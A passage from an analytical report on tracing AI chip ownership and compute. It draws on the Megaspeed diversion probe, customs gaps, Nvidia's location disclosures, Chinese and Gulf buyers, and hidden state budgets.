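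US investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. They requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, so US exports to them require a licence. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion. The criminal investigation continues and may end without charges.

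Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says inspections by US and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia found nothing illegal, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that it had not cleared the company. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to count its GPUs, but Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* notes that the company has not disclosed how many it owns.

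Nvidia has become more cautious about defending its customer Megaspeed. In early December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". In remarks prepared for a hearing two days later, he said he wanted to "get to the bottom of this", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang vows to ‘get to the bottom’ of chip diversion*.

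Business filings summarised in Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations* put Megaspeed's assets at $33 million in 2023 and $3 billion in 2024. $3 billion would buy about 89,000 GPUs at about $33,800 each, the average price of its imports. Yet according to the same summary, Megaspeed spent only $844,555 in cash on investments in 2024. Either Megaspeed obtained most of its hardware on credit, it recorded the purchases elsewhere, or the summary has the wrong units.

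The 2025 accounts could be a better test. At the same average price, the missing 50,000 GPUs would have cost $1.7 billion. If Megaspeed sold them, the accounts should show either a large sale or a fall in the value of its hardware. If it still lists them as assets, its auditor should be able to establish where they are.

### Customs data, inspections and sales records

The exporting and importing countries each record a shipment, so investigators can compare their figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy 64,000 to 107,000 GPUs at the prices used for Meta. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with smuggling. However, some of the servers may have held no AI chips, and countries sometimes classify or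 date shipments differently. The difference may also include servers from the Supermicro or Megaspeed cases, so adding it to those cases could count some chips twice.

Chinese procurement records can identify buyers, unlike customs totals. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, found that universities and research institutes in China bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These amounts are far smaller than Epoch AI's estimate, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the true volume.

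Inspections can show where chips are only on the day of the visit, and prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Supermicro case deceived an inspector. Officials may also trace part of a shipment's route without learning where it ended up. In a separate case, Singapore's law minister told reporters that servers had gone on to Malaysia but that he did not know whether they had stayed there (Fortune, 2025).

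Financial records have been most useful to investigators who could demand details of individual transactions. US officials used Nvidia's sales records to list what Megaspeed should have had, and an inspector could compare that list with the machines on site. Prosecutors have since subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in the Supermicro and Megaspeed investigations, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. Malaysia's inquiry includes its central bank and tax authority, which can look for payments that match a resale. Outside reviewers don't have access to any of these records.

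### What Nvidia's location figures show

In its annual report for the fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia broke down revenue by the country of the customer's billing address, which is not necessarily where the chips are. Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2%. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore offices to handle invoices. Using the 18% to estimate Singapore's computing capacity would therefore overstate it at least ninefold.

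Nvidia's newer filings report revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. This makes Taiwan look like a major buyer, because many server assemblers have their headquarters there. But Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

The estimate attributes 76% of Taiwan's total to Western buyers, which leaves 24% for customers elsewhere. For every $10 billion of revenue in that total, the remainder is $2.4 billion, or 48,000 to 80,000 GPUs. The 76% figure also depends on what Nvidia knows about its customers' customers, so an intermediary that misreported the end user would distort it. Chips can also run outside the country where their buyer is headquartered, so an American company's chips in Malaysia could count as American.

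Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia has not wrongly credited the smuggled chips to its largest customers. If that is correct, the chips are part of the roughly one quarter of Nvidia's compute that has no listed owner.

Government licences add a little information about legal sales. US chipmakers have received approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so full delivery would add more than twice as much compute as China's earlier official purchases. But the approvals only set a maximum, and buyers may take far fewer chips.

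### Chinese companies and state buyers

China's listed technology companies publish roughly the same information as American ones, but in less detail. The country's other chip buyers range from state telecom companies that publish their computing capacity to military units that publish very little.

| Owner | What it publishes | What outsiders lack |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and Baidu | Quarterly results and an audited annual report to the SEC, with total capex | Chip models, numbers and locations |
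| Tencent | Quarterly results and an audited annual report in Hong Kong, with total capex | Chip models, numbers and locations |
| China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom | Annual reports with capex and total AI computing capacity | Chip models, sites and users |
| Huawei | A voluntary annual report and documents for domestic bonds | AI chips made, sold and kept |
| ByteDance, TikTok's founder | No full public accounts | Capex, rentals and chips |
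| Local-government funds | Shareholders, registered capital and some bond documents | Hardware that each fund paid for |
| Military buyers | Some tenders and contract awards | Classified purchases |

Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is less than Meta's capex for 2025 alone. Tencent's capex was about 77 billion yuan, or $11 billion, in 2024. It later lowered its planned capex for 2025, citing the supply of AI chips, so its spending understated how much computing it wanted.

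The conversion from capex to chips is also wrong for these companies. Epoch AI reports that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls, and that they provided about 220,000 H100e. That is about $82,000 per H100e, compared with $12,000 to $20,000 for a GB200 at the prices used earlier. A billion dollars of Chinese capex spent on H20s therefore bought between a seventh and a quarter of the compute that Meta could have bought for the same money. Smuggled chips also cost more, up to twice the manufacturer's price.

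The state telecom companies' figures are easier to use. China Mobile reported 29.2 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of 2024, measured in 16-bit operations. An H100 performs about 0.99 quadrillion such operations per second, so the reported capacity equals that of roughly 29,500 H100s. No American hyperscaler publishes an equivalent total. These totals still depend on the type of operation, since the same chips would have about twice the capacity in 8-bit operations.

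Huawei is the most important gap, because it designs China's leading AI chips, sells them and uses them in its own data centres. Its employees own it through a trade union body, so it has no public shareholders. Its accounts combine AI chips with telecom equipment and other products in a single business segment. Epoch AI has learned more than the accounts reveal by studying one site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where it estimates Huawei has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

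Army units and state-owned arms companies advertise part of what they buy. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts from 2020. These notices are useful for learning what the army wants AI to do, but they are a poor basis for counting chips because they would not include a classified cluster.

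### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them. They lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. That share covers all data centres, not just those with AI chips. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude such rentals, which US rules generally allowed.

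When a Chinese company rents servers in Malaysia, the evidence is split between the two countries. The Malaysian operator owns the servers and may be private. If the tenant is Alibaba, the rent is part of a much larger total of costs or lease commitments. If it is ByteDance, outsiders can't see the rent at all. An American owner's accounts may not show who uses the chips either. Epoch AI lists ByteDance among Oracle's AI cloud customers, so some of the chips in Oracle's capex probably serve a Chinese developer. Even if China accurately declared every chip on its territory, the declaration would leave out all of this capacity.

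In mid-November 2026 the US government began requiring data centres abroad that serve customers in certain countries to identify their end users. Nvidia also plans to require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool. These measures should produce records of users and locations that are missing from financial accounts, although neither the government nor Nvidia has to publish them.

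### Sovereign funds and AI companies in the Gulf

Gulf governments own much of the region's AI industry through investment funds. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) owns Humain, an AI company it launched in 2025. In Abu Dhabi, the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded MGX, which invests in AI companies and data centres. Humain, G42 and MGX are not listed and do not publish accounts as detailed as a US annual report.

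The funds themselves disclose more, mainly because they sell bonds to foreign investors. PIF publishes audited consolidated accounts, which showed about $1.15 trillion of assets at the end of 2024. But small items are not visible in consolidated totals. A purchase of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would cost $1.1–1.8 billion at the prices used earlier, less than 0.2% of PIF's assets.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each. At Epoch AI's estimate of 2,258 watts per chip, each full allocation would draw about 79 MW of IT power. The licence states the buyer, the chip and the maximum number, which no PIF account does.

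Disclosures by American partners are another source. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had placed the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in the United Arab Emirates. Outsiders therefore know most about Gulf capacity that involves a US exporter or cloud company. If a Gulf state bought Chinese chips for a state-owned data centre, neither source would cover it.

### Secret state budgets

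A government that pays for its own programme can leave even less evidence. The United States publishes a single yearly total for its National Intelligence Program, $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024, and keeps most of the breakdown secret. The 100,000-H100e cluster priced earlier at $2–3.5 billion would be 3% to 5% of that. China announced a 2025 defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan ($250 billion) with little detail, and the same cluster would be around 1% of it. Suppliers might still report the revenue, but US exemptions for classified work limit what they can reveal.

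The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost the United States about $2 billion between 1942 and 1945. The War Department requested much of the money under broad headings such as expediting production, and until 1944 almost nobody in Congress knew what it was for. Officials then briefed a few congressional leaders, who helped get further requests approved without debate.

Large listed companies did much of the work on the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, so its shareholders would have found no unexplained profit. The spending did attract the attention of Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war contracts. He asked about the plant in 1943 but dropped the matter at the request of the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. The Soviet Union learned of the project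 from spies.

A hidden AI programme would probably get its chips from one of a few designers, whose sales a government or treaty body could audit. Baker and colleagues also suggest interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work, none of which depends on published accounts. They consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple and well precedented, but warn that success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A finished data centre needs far fewer people than the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000, most of whom did not know what they were making.
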